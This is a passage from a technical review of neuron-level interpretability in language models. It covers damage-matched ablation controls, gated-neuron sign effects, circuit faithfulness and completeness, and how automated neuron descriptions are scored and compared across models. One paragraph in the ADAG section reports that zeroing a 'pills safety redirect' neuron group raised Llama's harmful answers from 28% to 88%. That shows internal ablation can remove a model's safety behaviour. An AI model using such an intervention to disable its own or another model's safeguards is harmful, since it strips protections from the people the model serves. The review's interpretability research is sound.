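Matching the total damage is most informative when the researcher tests both sets on at least two tasks. Suppose ablating set A lowers a grammar score by 20 points and a general-knowledge score by 2. The grammar test may be more sensitive to damage of any kind. If ablating set B lowers the grammar score by 2 points and the knowledge score by 20, that explanation fails, because the grammar score should have fallen more in both cases. This pattern is called a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in neuropsychology in 1955 for comparisons between different brain injuries.

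Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they wrote pairs of slightly different problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two problems by the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changed with that activation. They then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on each of the other 45. The results are averages over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters:

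| Domain for which the neurons were chosen | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss of accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Here each domain's neurons serve as a control for the other domains' neurons. They were all selected by the same method and matter to some task, so they are much better controls than random neurons. Neurons that matter to every task would have produced large losses in both columns.

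The averages within domains are probably due in part to near-duplicates, since the tasks include arithmetic problems in different formats. Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, so Han and colleagues checked GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't do the reasoning. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, which is evidence that shared vocabulary alone doesn't explain the pattern.

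### Unusual neurons and their negative values

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (ICLR 2026) tests whether models use the small negative outputs of activation functions such as Swish, with a control that matches total damage. The experiments cover Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which all have gated neurons.

The researchers first selected neurons whose gate values have an unusual distribution. They ran each model on Wikipedia text, recorded every neuron's gate value on every token, and rescaled the values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then measured how far these values were from a bell curve, using the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is

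$$W = \int_0^1 \left|Q(u) - \Phi^{-1}(u)\right|\,du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the number below which a share $u$ of the gate values fall, and $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ is the corresponding number for the bell curve. A neuron with bell-shaped values has a distance of 0. One whose rescaled value is −1 on half of the tokens and 1 on the other half has a distance of about 0.54. The researchers call the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons.

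These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. One of them, in the ungated model Pythia 1.4B, strongly separates "for" from "the". Both values are negative in eight of the ten pairs it separates most strongly.

For the intervention, the researchers took the top 1% of neurons in each layer, about 4,600 in Llama, and replaced each gate value $z$ with

$$z' = \max(z, 0)$$

Negative gate values become zero, which makes the neuron's activation zero as well. This removes the two sign combinations with a negative gate value and leaves the two with a positive gate value unchanged.

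The first control applied the same change to a random 1% of neurons. It had little effect on perplexity, so it couldn't rule out general damage. The second control changed more and more neurons, starting with those whose distributions were most bell-shaped, until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen as much as it did with the selected 1%. In the grammar and benchmark tests, this control changed 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

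### Grammar against other abilities

The researchers tested the model's grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Unusual 1% | Random 1% | Perplexity-matched |
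|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

In Llama and Mistral, the intervention reduced accuracy on TSE almost to chance, while the perplexity-matched control slightly improved it. The effect on BLiMP, which covers a wider range of grammar, was only two to five points. TSE covers just three kinds of dependency, one of which involves words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. On that kind, changing the selected neurons in only the first four layers of Llama raised the error rate by 20 points. The intervention therefore seems to severely impair the models' handling of some constructions and mildly impair their handling of grammar in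 general.

For the other half of the double dissociation, the researchers used eight multiple-choice benchmarks of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness. These are the average losses of accuracy across the eight, in percentage points:

| Model | Unusual 1% | Perplexity-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| Mistral | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen | 2.0 | 1.7 |

In Llama, the selected neurons added about 4 points of error and the control about 11, the reverse of the pattern for grammar. Mistral showed the same reversal. In Qwen, the selected neurons did slightly more damage than the control both on these benchmarks and on grammar. The double dissociation therefore holds in two of the three models.

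TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is an exception in all three models. In Llama, accuracy fell by 5.4 points with the selected neurons and by 2.3 with the control. The control raised accuracy by 3.5 points in Mistral and 2.5 in Qwen. A model with less knowledge may be less likely to repeat common misconceptions, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

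The match in perplexity is only approximate. For Llama, the paper reports that the perplexity increase is matched at a 35% share of neurons, but its benchmark tests used 40%. If 35% is correct, the control did slightly more overall damage than the selected neurons. That would make it more impressive that the control didn't harm grammar, but it would exaggerate the control's damage to other abilities.

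The control also spreads the damage over 20 to 50 times as many neurons as the selected set, so the two sets differ in more than the shape of their distributions. Many small changes might harm the model's grammar less than a few large ones. A stricter control would use a similarly small set of neurons with bell-shaped distributions that raises perplexity by the same amount when damaged, if such a set exists.

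### What the experiments add about negative values

The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B had a clear pattern at negative gate values, but Gerstner and Schütze didn't ablate it. These experiments provide causal evidence that negative gate values matter for thousands of neurons in three models. The perplexity-matched control suggests that they matter beyond the unusual neurons, because removing negative gate values from 40% of the most ordinary neurons in Llama considerably damaged other abilities.

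The researchers also tested whether the sign of Swish's output matters. For the top 2% of neurons in Llama, they reversed the sign whenever the gate value was negative, so that an output of −0.2 became 0.2. Perplexity rose from 6.5 to 2,277, far more than when they set the same outputs to zero. They conclude that reversing the sign is worse than removing the value because the sign carries information. But going from −0.2 to 0.2 is twice as large a change as going from −0.2 to 0. A comparison with changes of equal size, like the control for the language neurons, would show whether the sign or the size of the change explains the difference.

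Setting negative gate values to zero removes the neuron's output whether the linear value is positive or negative, so the results don't show which of these two combinations supports grammar. Nor do they show how many of the 4,600 neurons in Llama are responsible. The researchers found clear patterns in several neurons in Pythia 1.4B, such as one that separates "and" from other words, but they didn't ablate these one at a time. They also found that the intervention does more damage to layers that separate more pairs of inputs by giving both inputs negative values, but they describe this as only suggestive because the intervention is especially damaging to such pairs by design.

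### Faithfulness and completeness

A researcher can also ask how few neurons are enough to produce a behaviour. A set of components that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit. If the circuit is a good one, the model should still behave normally when everything outside the circuit is disabled, and it should lose the behaviour when only the circuit is disabled.

Arora and colleagues ran both tests on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts are the beginnings of sentences, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". Let $m$ be the average difference between the score of the correct verb and the score of the incorrect one. For a circuit $C$, the two measures are

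$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\mathrm{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the result for the whole model, and $m(C)$ is the result when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its mean activation. $m(\bar C)$ is the result when only the neurons in the circuit are set to their means, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when all neurons are. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

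Suppose the whole model scores the correct verb 5 points above the incorrect one, and setting every neuron to its mean reduces this gap to 1. If keeping only the circuit gives a gap of 4.6, the circuit's faithfulness is $3.6/4 = 0.9$. If removing only the circuit gives a gap of 1.4, its completeness is $0.4/4 = 0.1$. A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if the model has two copies of a mechanism, either copy may be faithful, but removing one leaves the other working, so completeness stays high.

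For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of prompts, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They kept the neurons that ranked highest on a score similar to the one Han and colleagues used. Their best version of the score, RelP, treats nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers when it calculates how a neuron affects the output. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

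Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each token position at which it appears in the circuit, so the 200 members include fewer than 200 different neurons. One neuron in layer 19, for example, appears at three positions in the same sentence type. The measures cover only the MLP neurons while attention keeps working, so these neurons are not the whole mechanism. The test prompts also follow the same templates as the prompts used to choose the neurons, so the results show that the circuit works for new words, but not that it handles agreement in ordinary text.

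### Neurons as units of study

Arora and colleagues' comparison of neurons with SAE features depended heavily on which values they used for the neurons. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which earlier comparisons had used. Switching to RelP, a newer scoring method, closed most of the remaining gap with circuits of SAE features. In tests on two Gemma 2 models with the older scoring method, neurons were also competitive with SAE features.

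This makes neurons a reasonable starting point for locating a computation in a model, but it doesn't show that the neurons are specific to agreement. Neither measure includes a second task, so a circuit could score well on both even if it also contained neurons that every task needs.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this for six other tasks in five models. Let $\Delta_{A,B}$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ when the circuit for task $B$ is missing. Their specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

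$$\Delta_{A,A} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_{A,B}$$

For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, the gap between damage to a circuit's own task and damage to other tasks was only 0.7 to 5.4 points, depending on the scoring method. For neuron circuits, it was 27 to 29 points. The exception was a task that requires working out which person a sentence refers to, where removing the neuron circuit had no effect. Earlier researchers had traced that ability to attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

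However, few of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of neurons for each example, and only about 4% of these were selected in at least half of the examples. This figure may be low partly because they selected so many neurons. Even their smallest setting, the top 1%, selects more than 2,000 neurons per example, ten times as many as the agreement circuit has, and many of the lower-ranked ones may be noise. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

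### Small circuits with unreadable members

A small circuit narrows down which neurons to examine, but some of them may still be hard to interpret, because the scores measure their combined effect. If 200 neurons each contribute a little to the choice between "have" and "has", the circuit can be faithful even though most of them respond to something else most of the time.

Arora and colleagues looked up the neurons in their circuits among the automatic descriptions from Choi and colleagues. In the agreement circuit, the highest-ranked neuron on the subject noun is the layer 19 neuron that appears at three positions. The description of its positive side mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), and the description of its negative side mentions references to objects or concepts. Neither mentions English plurals, although Arora and colleagues concluded from the neuron's top examples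 that its negative side responds to plural subjects such as "they".

The mismatch was greater in a circuit for adding numbers from 0 to 99. The influence of one layer-21 neuron on the model's answer almost perfectly separates sums ending in 1 from all others (AUROC 0.999). According to its description, the relevant side of the neuron responds to the word "and" before lists. This description may be accurate for ordinary text without helping to explain how the model adds.

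Some neurons in a set are much easier to interpret than others. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons for this question, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of the capital. But the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues chose them because they were easy to understand.

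*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, suggests one reason why so many members are hard to interpret. People reading top examples usually look at the token where a neuron is active and the words just before it. Beyond the first three layers of Llama, the eight preceding tokens increasingly failed to account for a neuron's activation. Many neurons in early layers also had their main effect on predictions several tokens later. ADAG therefore measures which earlier tokens drive each neuron and which predictions it affects, groups neurons with similar profiles, and has a language model describe each group.

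The label given to a group of neurons can also be misleading. The team applied the method to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. It labelled one group of 13 neurons "pills safety redirect" and another group of 23 "medication safety deflection". Setting the first group to zero raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, as its label would suggest, but setting the second to zero lowered the share to 0%, the opposite of what its label would suggest.

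## Scoring written descriptions of neurons

Ablation showed that the label "medication safety deflection" was misleading. A description of what activates a neuron is easier to test, because researchers don't have to change the model. Someone who has only the description predicts where the neuron will be active in a new text, and the researcher compares the predictions with the recorded activations. If the description is "years", the neuron should be active on "1959" and "2003" but not on "pizza". The result depends on which texts the researcher uses and how they turn the comparison into a single number, and a poor choice of either can make a bad description look good.

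### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the whole process for GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4. Both models are long outdated, but many later scoring methods build on this one. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the main steps:

1. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and took the five on which the neuron reached its highest activations.
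2. GPT-4 received each token of these excerpts with its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description.
3. GPT-4 then received only the description and predicted an activation for each token of some new excerpts. This step is the simulation.
4. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$.

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

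Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are averages over the tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions match perfectly apart from scale, and 0 means they are no help.

Suppose an excerpt has six tokens, including "1959" and "2003", and the description is "years". The simulation predicts an activation of 10 on both years and 0 elsewhere. If the real activations are 4 on "2003", 2 on "1959" and 0 elsewhere, the score is 0.93. If the activation on "1959" is 0 instead, the score drops to 0.63.

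GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the paper, reports that over 1,000 of them had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700, or 0.55% of the total. Some later papers give a lower share, such as the 0.33% in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which comes from treating "over 1,000" as 1,000.

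*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the average score was only 0.15 and that scores fell in later layers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and 0.15 to about 2%.

A low score doesn't show which part of the process failed. The neuron may have no short description, GPT-4 may have missed a good one, or it may have simulated the neuron badly from a good description. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low, which suggests that many of the neurons are hard to describe. OpenAI adds that most of the neurons with high scores are not very interesting.

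### A closer look at the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They took each description to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero when, and only when, the text contains something that fits the description. To test whether neurons failed to activate on text that fit, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases for each description and write a sentence containing each one. To test whether neurons also activated on text that didn't fit, they searched a large corpus for passages that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. Over 95% of the sentences were valid in a manual check, and the researchers left out those that were wrong or ambiguous.

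On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the examples that activated them fitted the descriptions (recall). The harmonic mean of these figures, the F1 score, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired the descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contain information about their neurons, but they are wrong too often to rely on. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

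Some of these errors arise because Huang and colleagues read the descriptions strictly, counting any activation above zero, however weak. GPT-4 had seen only the five excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, and OpenAI presented a score of 0.8 as a sign that the description covers most of the neuron's strongest activations.

Among the 300 neurons, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). The simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. But Huang and colleagues also identify a flaw in how Bills and colleagues chose the excerpts for scoring. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the excerpts. If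 a share $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that the excerpts used for scoring include it is about 0.5%, so the wrong description would nearly always get a perfect score. This calculation leaves out the five top excerpts, which contain "2000" and could easily mention "2001" as well. The flaw is more serious when the things a description wrongly includes rarely appear near the things that activate the neuron.

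Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict a description's concept from the neurons with the most similar descriptions. A probe on one such neuron had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.29 for one random neuron. With 16 neurons, the score was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random ones. The advantage of selected neurons shrank as the sets grew, as it did for the hallucination neurons.

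Some descriptions are too vague for any test to show whether they are correct. One of GPT-4's descriptions is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A vague description can pass or fail depending on how the person or model scoring it interprets it.

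### Whether the described neurons have the described effect

In their other test, Huang and colleagues checked whether changing the neurons had the effects expected from their descriptions. They used activation patching between two prompts. Suppose the model is completing "The year after 2023 is", and a researcher replaces a neuron's activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

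They wrote tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the descriptions. For each task they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, patched from the top 1% to all of them, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. On most tasks, patching these neurons worked about as often as patching random ones. Neurons chosen from descriptions involving numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than a comparison set of neurons that were active on the concept's tokens and inactive on others.

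Huang and colleagues chose the comparison set using the test inputs themselves, which gave it an advantage. Still, the comparison shows that the model contained neurons with much larger effects than those selected using the descriptions. Even these effects depended on large groups of neurons. In the first layer, it took the top 20%, or about 1,280 neurons, to produce 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

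These results count against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. They are weaker evidence against the descriptions' accuracy, because Bills and colleagues described only what activates a neuron. OpenAI's example is a neuron active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases. The test is also demanding, because it counts a neuron as having no effect if it shifts the scores of the possible answers without changing which answer scores highest.

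### Recall, precision and IoU

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that almost all published ways of scoring descriptions compare the same two lists of numbers. The activation vector contains the neuron's activation on each input, which can be a whole text or a single token. The concept vector records how well each input fits the description, according to human raters, existing labels or a model. In simulation scoring, the concept vector consists of GPT-4's predicted activations.

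Many scores require yes-or-no values. To get them, researchers typically set the highest activations, such as the top 5%, to 1 and the rest to 0, and they round the entries of the concept vector. If $a$ and $c$ are the resulting vectors, three common scores are

$$\mathrm{Recall} = \frac{a\cdot c}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Precision} = \frac{a\cdot c}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{a\cdot c}{\sum_i a_i+\sum_i c_i-a\cdot c}$$

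The product $a\cdot c$ counts the inputs that activate the neuron and show the described concept. Recall is therefore the share of activating inputs that show the concept, and precision is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the neuron. IoU (intersection over union) is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of inputs. Huang and colleagues define recall and precision the same way. Other papers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses.

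In the pet example, with the pictures in the order dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey and flamingo, the neuron's activation vector is $a = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The possible descriptions score as follows:

| Description | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1,0,1,0,0,0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | (0,1,0,0,0,0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | (1,1,1,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
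| Animal | (1,1,1,1,1,1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because all three activating pictures show animals. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU or F1 score. IoU and F1 always rank descriptions in the same order because F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$.

Researchers often check a description by showing people a neuron's top examples and asking whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal" when all the examples are pets. Raters may therefore approve descriptions that predict activations poorly. Lee and colleagues had five of the paper's authors rate descriptions from 1 to 5 while looking at displays of the neurons' activations. GPT-4's descriptions, written with the original prompt, averaged 4.4. In a separate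 test on neurons chosen in the same way, such descriptions had an average simulation score of only 0.23. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the simulation used a weaker model than GPT-4, but one would expect this contrast if the raters were mainly judging recall.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to find out which scores can detect a bad description. Both start with a correct concept vector and damage it:

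- In the missing-labels test, each 1 becomes 0 with a probability of one half. The concept is now too narrow, as "dog" is for the pet neuron.
- In the extra-labels test, random 0s become 1s until there are about twice as many 1s as before. The concept is now too broad. In the pet example, this turns "pet" into "animal".

A reliable score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in image and language models. They repeated the tests on idealised neurons that matched a concept perfectly and were active on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a score had to fall more than 90% of the time in every version. The table shows how often some of the 18 scores fell for units in real models:

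| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

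AUPRC is the area under the curve that shows precision at each level of recall. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on inputs that activate the neuron and the accuracy on inputs that don't. Only the five scores marked "Yes" clearly passed.

Most of the failures occur because many neurons are active on very few inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and its description fits those 100 texts and 100 others. The description is twice as broad as it should be, but its accuracy is 99.9% because it is right about all the texts that neither fit it nor activate the neuron. Its IoU of 0.5 and correlation of 0.71 reveal the problem.

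The same example shows why correlation fails when researchers calculate it on a mixture of top and random examples, as Bills and colleagues did. If they use 25 texts that activate the neuron and 25 random ones, the chance that the random ones include any of the 100 wrongly described texts is only about 2.5%. The rest of the time, the description gets a perfect score. This is another form of the problem in the "2001" example, and Oikarinen and colleagues think it explains why descriptions with such high simulation scores had such low F1 scores.

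Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a score is good. Cosine similarity, for example, changes if a constant is added to every activation, although this doesn't affect which inputs activate the neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct descriptions were known, most of them in the final layer of a classifier. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct pairs of units and descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. Recall reached 0.67, and correlation on top and random examples reached 0.66. Neurons in the middle of a model may behave differently from these units.

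Recall remains popular partly because raters need to look only at the inputs that activate the neuron. The other scores also require labels for inputs that don't activate it, and few of those show the concept. Researchers can include extra activating texts in a sample if they correct for this when calculating the score, for instance by weighting each text by the number of texts it represents. Even a well-chosen score applies only to the corpus it comes from. In the BERT experiment, a description that fitted a neuron's activations on Quora questions could still have failed to fit its activations on novels.

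### Tests with generated texts

Several newer methods have a language model write texts that fit a description and check whether these activate the neuron more than other texts do. Avrahamy and colleagues' test of ROTATE and the test of PRISM's descriptions both work this way. This guarantees enough examples of a rare concept, but it mostly measures whether texts that fit the description activate the neuron. Texts that activate the neuron without fitting the description have little influence on the result, so "dog" would easily pass as a description of the pet neuron.

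The instructions to the model that writes the texts can make the test easier still. Avrahamy and colleagues told it to use words from the description, take the description literally, and choose examples it was confident would strongly activate the neuron. The other texts had to be completely unrelated to the description, so the test contains no near misses, such as a text about wolves for a neuron that supposedly responds to dogs.

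Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated texts with real texts that activate the neuron, as Huang and colleagues did. The generated texts show how often text that fits the description activates the neuron, and the real texts show how often text that activates the neuron fits the description. The F1 score takes both kinds of error into account.

### Scoring one side of a gated neuron

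Gated neurons need an extra step before scoring, because a description may be correct for only one sign combination. For example, the "again" neuron shows a clear pattern only where both values are negative, and its strongest positive activations are elsewhere. A simulation based on the description "places where 'again' would fit" would miss those activations, so the description could get a low score even if it were correct about the cases it was meant to cover.

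One remedy is to set the activation to zero on all tokens outside the relevant sign combination before scoring. The same remedy applies to separate descriptions of a neuron's positive and negative sides, like those Transluce published for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A researcher who scores only one side also needs to report what share of tokens it covers. For the "again" neuron, the two negative values occur together on 17% of tokens, so even a description with a perfect score would not cover the neuron's behaviour on the other 83%.

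### Scores for randomly drawn neurons

Neurons in case studies tend to have unusually good descriptions, so their scores are a poor guide to the rest of the model. Lee and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions of two groups of neurons from GPT-2 XL, with equal numbers from each layer. The average simulation score was 0.12 for random neurons and 0.23 for neurons drawn at random from those that had scored above 0.35 in the original study.

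Neurons chosen for scoring above 0.35 averaged only 0.23 when Lee and colleagues tested them. They used GPT-3.5 for the simulation, which probably lowered the scores, and some of the neurons had presumably scored well the first time by luck. The choice of neurons also affected which method looked best. When Lee and colleagues compared the original prompt with four simpler ones, the original came first on the preselected neurons, which had been chosen because they scored well with that prompt, but it had no advantage on random neurons.

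Newer results can look much better because the researchers chose the neurons differently. With NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues report average correlations of 0.39 to 0.66 in three recent models, depending on the layer. But they tested only frequently active neurons and gave each one two to six descriptions on average, so these figures don't show that neurons in newer models are easier to describe than those in GPT-2 XL.

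Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used the same procedure to compare random neurons from several models. They released small five-layer language models trained on simple children's stories. In the ordinary (dense) models, any number of neurons can be active at once. In the sparse model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This forces each neuron to specialise.

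They drew 100 random neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its top examples, then used only the description to classify 20 new examples as active or inactive. Ten of these activated the neuron, with stronger activations more likely to be included, and ten did not. The score is the share classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
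|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, usual proportions | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, as wide as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The narrow model has as many neurons per layer as its residual stream has dimensions. The model with four times as many predicts text about as well as the sparse model and is closer to standard practice. Its score of 0.605 means the descriptions led to the right answer on about 12 of 20 examples, when guessing would get 10. The same average would result if 21% of the neurons had perfect descriptions and the rest had useless ones. For the sparse model, that share would be 73%.

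The dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored well below the sparse one, so the extra width explains only part of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons from the sparse model by hand and found a specific, understandable concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Because the neurons were chosen at random, they are better evidence about the whole model than hand-picked ones would be, though this evidence is mainly about what activates the neurons.

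The procedure probably favours the sparse model somewhat. Accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive examples is balanced accuracy, which failed the extra-labels test. A neuron in the sparse model is active on one token in 1,024 on average. A description twice as broad as it should be wrongly covers only about one inactive token in 1,000, and ten inactive examples will rarely include one. Neurons in the dense models are presumably active much more often, so the same mistake would be easier to detect. An F1 score or a correlation on ordinary text would show how much of the gap remains when overly broad descriptions lose points.

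## Whether a finding holds in other models

A random sample of neurons shows how far a result holds within one model. Testing it in a second model is harder, because neuron numbers are arbitrary. The "again" neuron is number 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B only by chance. Swapping it with neuron 12 of the same layer, along with all their weights, would not change the model's outputs. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ such orderings. In a gated model, reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ for any neuron also leaves the outputs unchanged, so one layer has $2^n\,n!$ equivalent versions. In a copy of OLMo-7B trained from a different random starting point, neuron 9634 would almost certainly do something else.

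Neurons with the same role in two separately trained models may have dissimilar weight vectors, because the models can use different directions in the residual stream for the same information. Instead of comparing weights directly, researchers can compare quantities that don't depend on these directions, such as the cosine between a neuron's input and output vectors, or the words whose scores the neuron raises.

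### Five kinds of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five respects in which components of two models can correspond. The right-hand column applies them to the "again" neuron:

| Respect | What the two components share | A possible match for the "again" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job | A neuron that raises the score of "again" where the word would fit |
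| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | It is in the last layer |
| Development | They emerge at the same point in training | It appears after the same number of training tokens |
| Relations | They interact with other components in the same way | It gets its input from the same kind of attention head |
| Weight geometry | Their weights have a similar structure | Its linear vector points roughly away from its output vector |

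Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two components the same. Comparing them in the other four respects shows how much else they have in common.

Trott tested two of these, position and development, on attention heads that attend from each token to the one before it. The test covered Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine random seeds of each, at 16 points in training. Trott scored each head by the average share of attention that a token gave to the token before it, leaving out the first token of each sentence.

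In all four models, the highest of these averages began to rise steeply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 training runs explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier and reached higher values.

Position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that the same model's ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words developed in much the same way across seeds, but the layer containing the key heads also varied.

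The test of timing was easier to pass than the test of position. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the data can't distinguish a head that emerged at step 600 from one that emerged at step 900. A single curve will also fit many models well if attention to the previous token starts low and ends high in all of them.

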